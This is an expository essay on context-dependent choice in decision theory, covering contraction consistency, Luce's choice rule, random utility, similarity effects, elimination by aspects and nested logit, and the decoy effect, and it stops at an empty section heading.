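# Context-dependent choice and the limits of a single utility ranking

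## What does it mean for choices to follow a single ranking?

In decision theory, choice is context-dependent when a person's choice between two options depends on what else is on offer. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, report an example from an online experiment with students. When asked to choose between camera A (average rating 9.1, 6 megapixels) and camera B (average rating 8.3, 9 megapixels), 48% chose A and 52% chose B. Another question added camera C, which was worse than B on both counts, with an average rating of 8.1 and 7 megapixels. Only 2% chose C, but B's share rose to 68% and A's fell to 30%. About 1,300 people answered each question.

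This conflicts with the standard theory of choice, in which a person ranks all the options once, from best to worst, and takes the highest one available. Adding camera C should affect only people who like C best, and they would choose C, so nobody should move from A to B. It looks as if many people either have no such ranking or do not choose by it in the simple way the theory assumes. But that conclusion depends on what "having a single ranking" means, and some of the several versions of the idea are much more demanding than others.

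### Choices without chance

An *option* is anything a person might choose, and a *menu* is the set of options on offer in one choice. For example, cameras A and B form one menu, and cameras A, B and C form another. A *strict ranking* puts all the options in one order, without ties, and that order is the same for every menu. A person's choices *follow* the ranking if she always chooses the highest-ranked option on the menu. *Value maximisation* expresses the same idea in numbers. Each option has one fixed number, its *utility*, and the person chooses whichever option on the menu has the highest utility.

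None of this restricts what the ranking contains. As Osborne and Rubinstein point out, someone who always picks the most painful option counts as rational in this sense. A ranking describes only the pattern of someone's choices, so she can follow one without consulting it or even comparing options. Suppose an employer interviews candidates in alphabetical order and hires the first who is good enough, or the last candidate if nobody is. Her choices follow a ranking that has the good-enough candidates at the top in alphabetical order and everyone else below them in reverse alphabetical order, because she always hires the highest-ranked candidate available.

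Following a single ranking is a demanding condition. With three options, there are 24 ways to assign one choice to every menu, and only six of them follow a ranking.

How could an observer tell, from the choices alone? The test is *contraction consistency*, which Amartya Sen called property α: if a person chooses an option from a menu, she also chooses it from any smaller menu that contains it. Write $f(M)$ for the option she picks from menu $M$. The condition is then

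$$\text{if } N \subset M \text{ and } f(M) \in N, \text{ then } f(N) = f(M).$$

When the number of options is finite and the person picks exactly one option from every possible menu, her choices follow a strict ranking if and only if they satisfy contraction consistency.

Choices that follow a ranking satisfy contraction consistency, because the highest-ranked option in $M$ is also the highest-ranked in any part of $M$ that contains it. Conversely, suppose her choices satisfy contraction consistency. Let $a_1$ be her pick from all $n$ options, $a_2$ her pick once $a_1$ is gone, $a_3$ her pick once both are gone, and so on. Rank the options in that order. For any menu $M$, let $a_m$ be its highest-ranked member. Every option in $M$ is in $\{a_m, a_{m+1}, \dots, a_n\}$, and she picks $a_m$ from that menu. By contraction consistency she also picks $a_m$ from $M$, so her choices follow the ranking.

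To turn the list into a utility function, we can assign $n$ to $a_1$, $n-1$ to $a_2$, and so on down to 1 for the last option. Any numbers in the same order would work, such as 1000, 7 and 2 instead of 3, 2 and 1, because only the order affects what she chooses. If ties are possible, the person may find several options on a menu equally acceptable, and contraction consistency is no longer enough. *Choice, Preferences and Utility* (Dean, 2015) sets out the second condition needed: if two options are both acceptable on a menu, adding more options must leave either both acceptable or neither.

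The theorem assumes that we observe choices from every possible menu, and it can fail if we don't. Dean gives an example in which an observer has seen a person choose only from pairs, taking $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$, and $c$ over $a$. No menu here is part of another, so contraction consistency holds trivially, but no ranking fits the cycle. If she is also offered all three, any choice violates contraction consistency, because she has turned down each option in one of the pairs. Observing every menu of two or three options is enough for the theorem, which helps because ten options make 1,023 menus.

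An orderly rule for choosing can still fail to follow a single ranking. A voter might always pick the middle candidate on a scale from left to right. From five candidates she picks the third. If the two on the far left drop out, she picks the fourth, although the third is still running. No single ranking fits both choices, because it would have to put the third above the fourth and the fourth above the third. For someone like this, the outcome can depend on the order in which she makes her decisions. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, describe a person who picks $a$ from $\{a,b,c\}$ but $b$ from $\{a,b\}$. She ends up with $a$ if she chooses among all three at once, but with $b$ if she first turns down $c$ and then chooses between the other two.

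Anyone who took camera A from the pair and camera B from the three broke contraction consistency in the same way.

### The same question, a different answer

The theorem is difficult to apply to real people even without a third option, because people don't always give the same answer to the same question twice. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reports that when experimenters present pairs of gambles twice, with about the same average payoff but different risk, people typically change their minds in about 25% of pairs. In the most thorough of these studies, from 2001, the economist John Hey gave 53 people the same hundred pairs of gambles in each of five sessions and paid them according to their choices. On average they changed 11% of their answers between the first session and the second, and nobody repeated all of them. Practice helped only a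 little, as they still changed 9% between the fourth and fifth sessions. Only one of the 53 gave identical answers throughout the last three sessions.

Taken literally, then, the idea of a strict ranking fits almost nobody's choices. But this is rather weak evidence against a stable ranking. Hey's participants had to pick one gamble from each pair and could not declare a tie, so some of the switching may just be indifference. Much of the rest could be ordinary wavering around a stable ranking. Earlier work by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee (1951) fits that reading. As they raised the prize in a gamble, a person accepted it more often, and the frequency followed a smooth S-shaped curve, much like the curves for telling apart two weights or two sounds. The natural response is to ask how likely a person is to choose an option, rather than which option they choose.

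$p(x,M)$ is the probability of choosing option $x$ from menu $M$. Researchers estimate it either by asking one person many times or by asking many people once, and the two are easy to confuse. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) notes that a 60% share for one option could mean that everyone chooses it 60% of the time, or that 60% of people always choose it and the others never do. The camera figures are shares of a group of people, so they could mean either.

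### Four conditions on choice probabilities

Once probabilities replace single choices, "one ranking" splits into several conditions of different strength.

The strictest of the four is the *constant-ratio rule*, which the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce put forward in the late 1950s. The ratio of two options' choice probabilities is the same on every menu that contains both:

$$\frac{p(x,M)}{p(y,M)} = \frac{p(x,\{x,y\})}{p(y,\{x,y\})}.$$

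Luce proved that, so long as no option is hopeless against any other, this holds exactly when each option has a fixed positive weight $v$ and people choose in proportion to the weights:

$$p(x,M) = \frac{v(x)}{\sum_{y \in M} v(y)}.$$

If $a$, $b$ and $c$ have weights 3, 2 and 1, a person choosing from all three picks them with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Without $c$, the probabilities of $a$ and $b$ are 3/5 and 2/5. The ratio of $a$ to $b$ is 3 to 2 in both cases, so adding $c$ reduces their probabilities by the same proportion. Luce started from the choice axiom, which amounts to the same thing. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) describes it as narrowing a menu to a part of it and then choosing within that part. Here the probability of narrowing to $\{a,b\}$ is 5/6 and the probability of choosing $a$ within that pair is 3/5. Their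 product is 1/2, the same as the probability of choosing $a$ directly from all three.

The utilities in the previous section only order the options, but the ratios between these weights also matter. An option with weight 4 is chosen twice as often as one with weight 2. If we write $v(x) = e^{\alpha(x)}$, the formula becomes the logit rule, or softmax. It is widely used in applied work. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm remark in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* that every logistic regression on choices between separate options assumes it.

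*Simple scalability*, an idea Si credits to David Krantz (1964), keeps the fixed value for each option but drops the particular formula. For pairs and triples,

$$p(x,\{x,y\}) = F_2[u(x),u(y)], \qquad p(x,\{x,y,z\}) = F_3[u(x),u(y),u(z)],$$

where each function $F$ rises with the option's own value and falls with the values of the others. Take the weights 3, 2 and 1 again, and imagine someone who concentrates harder when there is more to choose from, so that she uses the plain weights for pairs but squares them for triples. From $\{a,b\}$ she chooses $a$ with probability 0.60. From all three she chooses $a$ with probability 9/14, or 0.64, $b$ with 0.29 and $c$ with 0.07. The ratio of $a$ to $b$ has moved from 1.5 to 2.25, which breaks the constant-ratio rule. But $a$ is still ahead of $b$, and $b$ of $c$. Under simple scalability the margins can change from menu to menu and the order of popularity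 cannot.

Researchers can test simple scalability with pairs alone. If people choose $a$ over $b$ at least half the time, and $b$ over $c$ at least half the time, then simple scalability requires them to choose $a$ over $c$ at least as often as they make either of those choices. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. Rieskamp and colleagues list many studies in which it fails. In these studies, 25% of triples violated it when people chose between money gambles, 26% when the prizes were cigarettes, and 46% when people picked which of two celebrities they would like to talk to for an hour. In *Multi-Attribute Probabilistic Choice Models*, Wickelmaier (2009) found that five of 20 triples violated the condition when men under 30 judged which of two drugs was more dangerous. Luce's rule also fitted those judgements badly.

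A failure like that doesn't necessarily mean that people lack rankings. Si takes an example from an experiment on snacks. KitKat beat M&M's with a share of 0.84, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks with 0.58, and KitKat beat Fruit Snacks with only 0.61. Under simple scalability, KitKat should have done better against Fruit Snacks, the weakest of the three, than against M&M's. But the following crowd produces exactly those shares, even though everyone in it always chooses by a fixed ranking.

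| Ranking, best first | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Many people like chocolate best, a large minority like fruit best, and KitKat is the clear favourite among the chocolates. Si finds that such differences in taste account well for the failures of simple scalability in two existing datasets, one on snacks and one on judging whether images look alike.

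The crowd in the table is an instance of a *random utility model*. In such a model each choice follows some ranking, but which ranking it is varies, either between people or within one person from moment to moment. The essential restriction is that the rankings come from one probability distribution that does not depend on the menu. In symbols, each option has a random utility $U(x)$, all of them have one joint distribution, and

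$$p(x,M) = \Pr[\,U(x) > U(y) \text{ for every other } y \in M\,].$$

If the people in the table met all three snacks together, 61% would take KitKat, 39% Fruit Snacks, and nobody M&M's.

*Regularity* is the mildest of the four conditions. Adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing an option already there:

$$p(x, M \cup \{y\}) \le p(x,M).$$

In the snack example, a single ranking allows KitKat's share to fall from 0.84 to 0.61 when Fruit Snacks is added to a choice between KitKat and M&M's, but it does not allow Camera B's share to rise from 0.52 to 0.68. With 1,300 answers to each question, chance would seldom move a share by more than about four points, so sampling error cannot explain a rise of sixteen. Differences in taste cannot explain it either, as long as the mix of tastes was the same for both questions.

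### How the four conditions fit together

The constant-ratio rule implies the other three conditions. It implies simple scalability because Luce's formula rises with an option's own weight and falls with the others', and it implies regularity because an extra option only adds to the denominator. It also implies random utility, though this is less obvious. We can draw a ranking by choosing the top option from the whole set with Luce's probabilities, then the next from what remains, and so on. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ have weights 3, 2 and 1, the rankings that put $a$ above $b$ are $abc$, $acb$ and $cab$, with probabilities 20/60, 10/60 and 6/60. These add up to 0.60, which is what Luce's formula gives for the pair. Adding independent double-exponential noise to each option's utility leads to the same result. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*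 (Yellott, 1977) examines that connection.

Random utility implies regularity, because an option that ranks highest in a menu also ranks highest in any subset of that menu that contains it. Neither simple scalability nor regularity implies the other, as the examples above prove.

| Example | Constant ratio | Simple scalability | Random utility | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 3, 2, 1 on every menu | holds | holds | holds | holds |
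| The same weights, squared for triples | fails | holds | fails | fails |
| The snack crowd | fails | fails | holds | holds |

The chooser who concentrates harder on triples has one fixed value for each option, yet adding $c$ raises the probability of choosing $a$ from 0.60 to 0.64. In the snack crowd, adding an option never raises another option's share, yet no single scale of values fits the shares. A finding can therefore contradict "one fixed value per option" without contradicting "everyone has a ranking", and the reverse is also possible.

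### A name to be careful with

Much of the literature states its results in terms of "independence of irrelevant alternatives", or IIA, but authors use the name for different conditions. Rubinstein and Salant use it for contraction consistency. Wickelmaier uses it for the constant-ratio rule, as does *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021). Rieskamp and colleagues mostly mean something weaker than the constant-ratio rule: if $a$ is chosen over $c$ at least as often as $b$ is, then $a$ must also be chosen over any other option $d$ at least as often as $b$ is. This condition concerns only the order of the probabilities, and Amos Tversky and Edward Russo proved in 1969 that it is equivalent to strong stochastic transitivity. A footnote in their review also equates it with Sen's property α, although that property is a condition on single choices and involves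 no probabilities.

Whether the camera choices violate IIA depends on which definition of IIA is used. If the same mix of people answered both questions, some of them must have violated contraction consistency. The choices also violate the constant-ratio rule, because the ratio of A to B drops from 0.92 to 0.44. But they satisfy a condition that concerns only the order of A and B, because more people chose B than A on both menus.

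The two conditions that share this name are related. Luce thought of his axiom as the probabilistic counterpart of a principle of Kenneth Arrow's, which for single-valued choice is contraction consistency. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues made the connection exact by dropping the assumption that every option has some chance of being chosen. A person then satisfies Luce's axiom exactly when the options she might choose from each menu are the highest ranked in a single ranking that allows ties, and she breaks ties with probabilities proportional to fixed weights.

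### Who found the effects

The economist Gerard Debreu challenged Luce's rule almost at once. In his 1960 review of Luce's book, he proposed a thought experiment in which a music lover chooses between a Beethoven recording and a Debussy recording, then finds a second, nearly identical Beethoven recording on the shelf. The second Beethoven should take its share of choices mostly from the first. In 1972 Tversky named this pattern the similarity effect and built a theory of choice, elimination by aspects, to explain it.

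Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the attraction effect in 1982. In this effect, adding an inferior option makes people more likely to choose the option that beats it, as adding camera C did for camera B. A year later Huber and Puto described a variant in which the added option looks like a bad deal but is not worse on every count. In 1989 Itamar Simonson reported the compromise effect, a tendency to choose the middle option, in a study that included choices between cameras. Simonson and Tversky then worked on principles that might explain several of these effects, and in 1993 they published a model in which an option's value depends partly on its advantages and disadvantages relative to the rest of the menu.

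## Why does a new option take most from the option it resembles?

Suppose Debreu's music lover chooses a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony with probability 60% and a recording of Debussy's string quartet with probability 40%. She is then also offered a second recording of the Eighth, with the same orchestra but a different conductor. If she was going to take the Debussy, she presumably still will, so it keeps its 40%. Otherwise she now has to choose between the two conductors, so each Beethoven recording gets about 30%.

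Under Luce's constant-ratio rule, by contrast, weights of 3 for each Beethoven and 2 for the Debussy would reduce the Debussy to 25% and give each Beethoven 37.5%. Adjusting the formula doesn't help, because the order of popularity changes in the example, putting the Debussy ahead of both Beethovens, and this also contradicts simple scalability.

Transport researchers use a version with simpler numbers. Half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company adds a red bus that is otherwise identical.

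| | Car | Blue bus | Red bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the red bus | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| Constant-ratio rule | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Intuition | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Under the constant-ratio rule, a third of the drivers would switch to the bus if some buses were painted red. With nine colours of bus, only a tenth of commuters would still drive. A planner who used the rule to forecast the effect of a new bus line could be badly wrong, and learned scoring models that use the same formula make similar errors when options are duplicated.

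These are thought experiments, and few people would dispute the answer for two nearly identical buses. The effect of resemblance is less obvious when the options are only somewhat alike, and researchers needed experiments to show that it still matters.

### Similar options are easier to compare

Most of the early experiments offered only two options at a time, but resemblance can matter there too. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) retells an example from the statistician L. J. Savage. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except for small improvements such as a bell. The child still can't decide between the pony and either bicycle, but immediately picks the better bicycle over the plain one.

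Suppose the child chooses the plain bicycle over the pony half the time, and the bicycle with the bell over the plain one every time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time, so adding a bell would have to raise the bicycle's share of choices against the pony from half to all.

In 1969, Tversky and Russo tested this idea by showing prison inmates in Michigan many pairs of rectangles and asking which had the larger area. Two of the rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and inmates comparing them chose each half the time. A third rectangle was slightly larger than both. Inmates correctly chose it 85% of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape, although the difference in area was the same. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 85%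 in both cases.

This is good evidence because the question has a correct answer. Differences in taste could explain the snack choices in the previous section, but they have no obvious role in judging areas.

Gambles show the same pattern. Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, list a 1963 study by Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak among the first to find that the order of two options' choice probabilities can depend on what else is available. A later example from Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which Rieskamp and colleagues describe, makes the reason easier to see. It uses three gambles, each worth about 87 cents on average:

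| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 29% | $3.00 |
| B | 5% | $17.50 |
| C | 9% | $9.70 |

People favoured A over B with a frequency of 0.59 and B over C with a frequency of 0.72, so they should have favoured A over C with a frequency of at least 0.72, but the figure was 0.51. B and C offer similar chances of winning, so people attend to the prizes, and B's is much bigger. A differs from C in both respects, and neither difference stands out. The result was the same whether or not people received the gambles' payoffs. This evidence is slightly indirect because Mellers and colleagues asked how strongly people preferred one gamble to the other, and the reviewers converted the answers into choice proportions.

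In a 2012 experiment, Alireza Soltani, Benedetto De Martino and Colin Camerer adjusted two lotteries for each of 21 Caltech students until the student chose each about half the time. A third lottery was better in every way than the safer of the two. Students chose it over the safer lottery 95% of the time, but over the riskier one only 78% of the time. Because the experimenters matched the lotteries to each student, differences in taste are a less likely explanation here than in a survey.

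Similarity affects animals' choices too. Female túngara frogs choose mates by their calls. In an experiment that He and Natenzon report, the frogs chose call B over call A in 63% of trials and A over C in 84%, but B over C in only 69%. Calls A and C were more alike than B and C.

The celebrity study, in which 46% of triples violated strong stochastic transitivity, is harder to interpret because its data combine choices from different people. David Rumelhart and James Greeno ran it in 1971 with 234 people. RDocumentation's *celebrities* lists nine names: three politicians, three athletes and three actresses. Each result counts how many people chose each name, so Lyndon Johnson, for example, beat Harold Wilson by 159 votes to 75. Someone who likes films may always choose actresses, while someone who likes sport always chooses athletes. The violations could therefore come from differences in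 taste between people, as they did in the snack crowd.

### What Tversky and Russo proved

These experiments tested strong stochastic transitivity, while Debreu's example was about independence from other options. Tversky and Russo's theorem shows that, for choices from pairs, the two conditions are equivalent to each other and to simple scalability. Ryan's *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I* (2016) gives a short proof.

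Write $p(a,b)$ for the probability of choosing $a$ from the pair $\{a,b\}$. The relevant form of independence concerns only order:

$$p(a,c) \ge p(b,c) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad p(a,d) \ge p(b,d).$$

The useful step is to let $d$ be $b$ itself. By convention $p(b,b)=1/2$, so the condition becomes

$$p(a,c) \ge p(b,c) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad p(a,b) \ge \tfrac12.$$

So the winner of a direct comparison must also do at least as well against any third option.

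Suppose that $p(a,b)$ and $p(b,c)$ are both at least 1/2. Because $a$ does at least as well as $b$ when the two are compared, it also does at least as well against $c$ as $b$ does, so $p(a,c) \ge p(b,c)$. Similarly, $b$ does at least as well against $a$ as $c$ does, so $p(b,a) \ge p(c,a)$, which is the same as $p(a,c) \ge p(a,b)$. Therefore $p(a,c)$ is at least as large as both $p(a,b)$ and $p(b,c)$, which is strong stochastic transitivity.

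For the other direction, assume strong stochastic transitivity and suppose $p(a,b) \ge 1/2$. We need to show that $p(a,c) \ge p(b,c)$.

- If $p(b,c)$ is at least 1/2, transitivity gives the result directly.
- If $p(b,c)$ is below 1/2 and $p(a,c)$ is not, the result is immediate.
- If both are below 1/2, then $c$ beats $a$, and $a$ at least ties with $b$. Transitivity gives $p(c,b) \ge p(c,a)$, which is the same as $p(a,c) \ge p(b,c)$.

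The full equivalence needs a slightly stricter version of transitivity, in which $a$ beats $c$ by a larger majority than either $a$ over $b$ or $b$ over $c$ whenever both of those majorities are strict. Without it, $a$ could beat $b$ and still do no better than $b$ against $c$.

The two equal rectangles tie with each other, so they should do equally well against the larger one. But one of them "won" 15% of the time and the other 33%. By the theorem, no assignment of fixed values to the rectangles can produce those figures, whatever formula turns the values into probabilities.

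In a 1985 experiment by Jerome Busemeyer, people chose between a sure amount and one of two gambles. Both gambles paid nothing on average, but one typically varied by about 5 cents and the other by about 50. When the alternative was a sure loss of one cent, people took the low-risk gamble 75% of the time and the high-risk gamble 56%. When it was a sure gain of one cent, the order reversed, and they took the low-risk gamble 30% of the time and the high-risk gamble 50%. The two-cent difference between the sure amounts matters much more when a gamble's payoff is usually within a few cents of zero than when it typically varies by 50.

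The bus example, however, passes every test on pairs. Commuters split evenly between the car and either bus, and would presumably split evenly between the two buses, so strong stochastic transitivity holds. The problem appears only when all three options are on the menu. The experiments on pairs therefore support the idea that similarity matters, but they don't directly measure how much a new option takes from each of the old ones. Tversky's 1972 experiments included menus of three gambles, college applicants or patterns of dots. The constant-ratio rule failed in the expected direction for gambles and applicants, but it held up fairly well when people judged which pattern had the most dots.

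### Elimination by aspects

To explain such results, Tversky proposed that people don't give each option an overall value at all. They narrow down the menu one feature at a time. An *aspect* is a feature that an option either has or lacks, such as being a bus or costing less than $500. Each aspect has a positive weight that reflects its importance. Kohli and Jedidi set out the procedure as an algorithm:

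1. Find the aspects that some of the remaining options have and others lack.
2. Draw one of these aspects at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Eliminate every option that lacks it.
4. Repeat until only one option is left.

An aspect that every option has can't eliminate anything, so it has no effect on the choice. With two options, only the differences between them count:

$$p(x,\{x,y\}) = \frac{\text{weight of aspects only } x \text{ has}}{\text{weight of aspects only } x \text{ has} + \text{weight of aspects only } y \text{ has}}.$$

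Small differences are decisive between similar options because the features the options share don't affect the choice. *A Choice Model with Infinitely Many Latent Features* (Görür, Jäkel and Rasmussen, 2006) works through an example of Tversky's. A traveller likes trips to Paris and Rome equally, and one travel agency adds a small bonus to the Paris trip. If each trip has weight 1 and the bonus has weight 0.01, the traveller always chooses Paris with the bonus over plain Paris, because the bonus is the only difference. But she chooses Paris with the bonus over Rome with probability 1.01/2.01, or 50.2%.

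The first comparison shouldn't be treated as certain, because people sometimes choose the worse option by mistake. Görür and colleagues therefore allow for a small probability that the person isn't paying attention and picks at random.

With three options, $a$ can win in three ways. The first aspect drawn may belong to $a$ alone, which ends the process. It may belong to $a$ and $b$, in which case $a$ still has to beat $b$. Or it may belong to $a$ and $c$, and then $a$ has to beat $c$. Write $w(a)$ for the total weight of the aspects that only $a$ has, $w(ab)$ for those that only $a$ and $b$ share, and $K$ for the sum of all six such weights. Then

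$$p(a,\{a,b,c\}) = \frac{w(a) + w(ab)\,p(a,\{a,b\}) + w(ac)\,p(a,\{a,c\})}{K}.$$

For the buses, give the car's own aspects a weight of 1, the aspects the two buses share a weight of 0.99, and each colour a weight of 0.01. Each bus then has a total weight of 1, so the commuter splits evenly between the car and either bus. With all three available, $K$ is 2.01, and

$$p(\text{car}) = \frac{1}{2.01} = 0.498, \qquad p(\text{blue}) = \frac{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.5}{2.01} = 0.251.$$

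The red bus also gets 0.251, so the split is almost exactly one half for the car and one quarter for each bus. This split depends on how much the buses have in common. If they shared only half their weight, the car would get 40% and each bus 30%. If they shared nothing, each option would get a third, because elimination by aspects reduces to Luce's rule when no two options share an aspect.

The theory also fits real data from paired comparisons reasonably well. Luce's rule fitted young men's judgements of which drugs are more dangerous badly, and Wickelmaier improved the fit by adding two shared aspects, one for every drug except alcohol and one for the three drugs he classed as illegal (ecstasy, heroin and cocaine). The second aspect has a weight of 0.140, compared with 0.014 for ecstasy's own aspect and 0.027 for cocaine's. Ecstasy should therefore be judged more dangerous than tobacco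 with a probability of 0.97, but cocaine should be judged more dangerous than ecstasy with a probability of only 0.66, because both are illegal. The observed shares were 0.96 and 0.65. This is a fit to existing data rather than a prediction, and it helps to know in advance which drugs to group together.

### What elimination by aspects cannot produce

Tversky thought of each order of aspects as a state of mind that determines the choice on one occasion but can differ on the next. Each order also ranks the options, since an option that has the first aspect beats one that lacks it, the next aspect breaks ties, and so on. Elimination by aspects is therefore a random utility model, so the similarity effect is compatible with a mixture of rankings. Kohli and Jedidi make the link explicit by giving an independent random utility to each aspect instead of each option. The person goes through the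 aspects from highest utility to lowest.

Like any random utility model, elimination by aspects satisfies regularity, so it cannot produce an attraction effect that raises an option's share. It therefore can't explain the camera experiment. If each aspect is a threshold for ratings or megapixels, such as "at least 8 megapixels", then camera B has every aspect that camera C has. Selecting an aspect that B and C share but A lacks eliminates A, and B then wins, as it would have without C. Selecting an aspect that A and B share but C lacks eliminates only C. So adding C should not change B's share.

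The theory also fails to produce the compromise effect, in which an option gains from being in the middle. Suppose one camera is two steps up in quality, another is two steps cheaper, and a third is one step up in quality and one step cheaper, with each step given a weight of 1. The theory predicts an even split between the high-quality camera and the middle one when only those two are available. Adding the cheapest camera gives the two extremes 37.5% each and the middle one 25%. The middle camera does worse because it shares aspects with both of the others.

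Shiina, in *When Choice Effects Compete*, modifies elimination by aspects so that simulations reproduce all three effects. Later theories of how the mind makes choices also try to explain the three together.

### Letting the utilities move together

Economists instead kept the assumption that people choose the option with the highest utility. In the logit model, each option's utility has a fixed part and a random part, and the random parts are independent across options. This independence assumption fails for the buses. If a commuter finds the blue bus more appealing than usual this morning, perhaps because of rain or heavy traffic, she almost certainly feels the same about the red one. If the two utilities rise and fall together, adding a second bus hardly increases the chance that she prefers a bus to the car.

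The *nested logit* model, which the economist Daniel McFadden introduced in 1978, sorts the options into groups called nests. Random parts can be correlated within a nest but not between nests. A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controls the correlation within a nest, with lower values meaning that the options are closer substitutes. If the two buses form a nest and all three options have the same fixed utility, then

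$$p(\text{car}) = \frac{1}{1+2^{\lambda}}.$$

When $\lambda$ is 1, the random parts are independent and the car's share is one third. The share rises to 41% when $\lambda$ is 0.5 and approaches one half as $\lambda$ approaches 0.

The same parameter accounts for the rectangle results. Within a nest, the model divides the difference in fixed utility by $\lambda$ before turning it into a probability. Suppose the larger rectangle has a fixed utility 0.7 higher than the others. The logit formula gives it a 67% chance of being chosen over the rectangle with a different shape. If the two similar rectangles are in a nest with $\lambda = 0.4$, the difference between them becomes 1.75, and the larger one's chance of being chosen over the other rises to 85%. Tversky and Russo observed these same percentages.

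*Correlated probit* models use normal distributions for the random parts of utility and allow a separate correlation for each pair of options, so they don't need to sort the options into groups. If the buses' utilities have a correlation of 0.9, the car keeps about 45% of commuters.

*Mixed logit* models get their correlations from differences between people. Rieskamp and colleagues imagine an expensive luxury car and a cheap basic one, each with half the market because half the buyers care mainly about comfort and half about price. When a second cheap car comes out, the buyers who care about price divide between the two cheap cars, and the others keep buying the luxury one. This is close to elimination by aspects, except that in Tversky's theory one person's attention moves between comfort and price, while here each person's priorities stay the same. McFadden and Kenneth Train showed in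 2000 that mixed logit can approximate any random utility model under quite general conditions.

### Describing the effect without predicting it

That flexibility is also the main complaint against these models. Rieskamp and colleagues call them rather ad hoc, because they can describe many patterns of similarity after the fact but often can't predict which one will occur. Before the red bus is introduced, the only data are choices between the car and the blue bus. An even split is compatible with any value of $\lambda$, and so with any share for the car between a third and a half once the red bus is added. A researcher can put the two buses in one nest, but has to rely on common knowledge from outside the model that they are alike.

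Elimination by aspects has much the same problem, since somebody has to list the aspects. Görür and colleagues tried to infer them from choices instead. They simulated 100 choices for each pair of trips in the Paris and Rome example, and their method correctly found that the two Paris trips shared an aspect, as did the two Rome trips. But different sets of aspects can lead to the same choice probabilities, and with more options the inferred aspects can be hard to interpret.

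He and Natenzon offer a partial answer. For choices between two options, they show that nested logit, correlated probit and elimination by aspects are all versions of one formula:

$$p(x,\{x,y\}) = F\!\left(\frac{u(x)-u(y)}{d(x,y)}\right).$$

Each option keeps a fixed utility $u$, and the distance $d$ measures how different the two options are. The function $F$ increases with the ratio of the utility difference to $d$, so a given difference in utility affects the choice more when the options are more similar.

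Data can still contradict this formula, which holds exactly when choices satisfy *moderate* stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if people choose $a$ over $b$ with probability 0.6 and $b$ over $c$ with probability 0.8, they must choose $a$ over $c$ with probability above 0.6. The strong version requires at least 0.8. The rectangles, the Caltech lotteries and the frogs all violate the strong version and satisfy the moderate one. Wickelmaier's data mostly fit this pattern. When 39 listeners judged which of two audio formats sounded more enveloping, 23 of 56 tests violated the strong version and only two violated a moderate one.

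In both the lottery and frog data, options that the choices imply are close together also have similar measured attributes, such as the prizes and probabilities of lotteries or the speed and attractiveness of frog calls. This suggests that researchers could sometimes estimate similarity from the options' attributes, before observing any choices. But He and Natenzon's result covers only choices between two options, and they leave larger menus, where the red bus problem arises, for future work.

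## How can an inferior option raise the share of the option that beats it?

In all the models in the previous section, a new option can only take choices away from the options already on the menu. But in the camera experiment, B's share rose by 16 points when camera C was added, even though C resembled B and almost nobody wanted it. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) first demonstrated this pattern in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*.

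One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Camera B dominates camera C, but camera A doesn't, because C has more megapixels than A. This makes C *asymmetrically dominated*, meaning that one option on the menu dominates it and another doesn't. Researchers call such an option the *decoy*, the option that dominates it the *target*, and the remaining option the *competitor*.

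### Six products and 153 students

Huber and colleagues gave questionnaires to 153 students in business classes. Each student chose a beer, a car, a restaurant, a lottery ticket, a brand of instant film and a television set, from three options each time. Every option had just two attributes, and the instructions were to decide on that information alone. The beers had a price per six-pack and an average quality rating from a blind taste test:

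| | Price | Quality (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

The decoy costs the same as the target and tastes worse, so there is no obvious reason to buy it. But it is 80 cents cheaper than the competitor, so the competitor doesn't dominate it. Only about 2% of the students' choices were decoys.

The researchers split the students at random into four groups and showed each group a different decoy. The target was the $1.80 beer for two of the groups, as in the table, and the $2.60 beer for the other two. One of the groups with the $2.60 target saw a decoy that matched the target's quality of 70 but was priced at $3.00. Two weeks later, some of the students answered the same questions again with the decoys removed.

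Without a decoy, 43% of students preferred the $1.80 beer and 57% preferred the $2.60 beer. Adding the decoy to the table raised the $1.80 beer's share to 63%, while the $3.00 decoy raised the $2.60 beer's share to 75%. Either beer could therefore win a clear majority, depending on which decoy was listed with it.

With six products and four groups, there are 24 such comparisons. The target's share rose in 18 of them, and by about 9 points on average across all 24. The gain was largest for television sets (16 points) and cars (13), followed by restaurants and beers (about 10 each), and smallest for film (4) and lotteries (2).

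Regularity rules out any rise in an existing option's share when a new option is added, but just counting violations would be misleading here. If nobody picks the decoy, the shares of the target and the competitor add up to 100% with or without it, so any change raises one of them, even if it is only sampling error. Huber and colleagues make this point and remark that such violations would be rather uninteresting. They predicted that the target would gain. By chance alone it should have gained in about 12 of the 24 comparisons, but it gained in 18, which is significantly more.

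### How solid is the nine-point gain?

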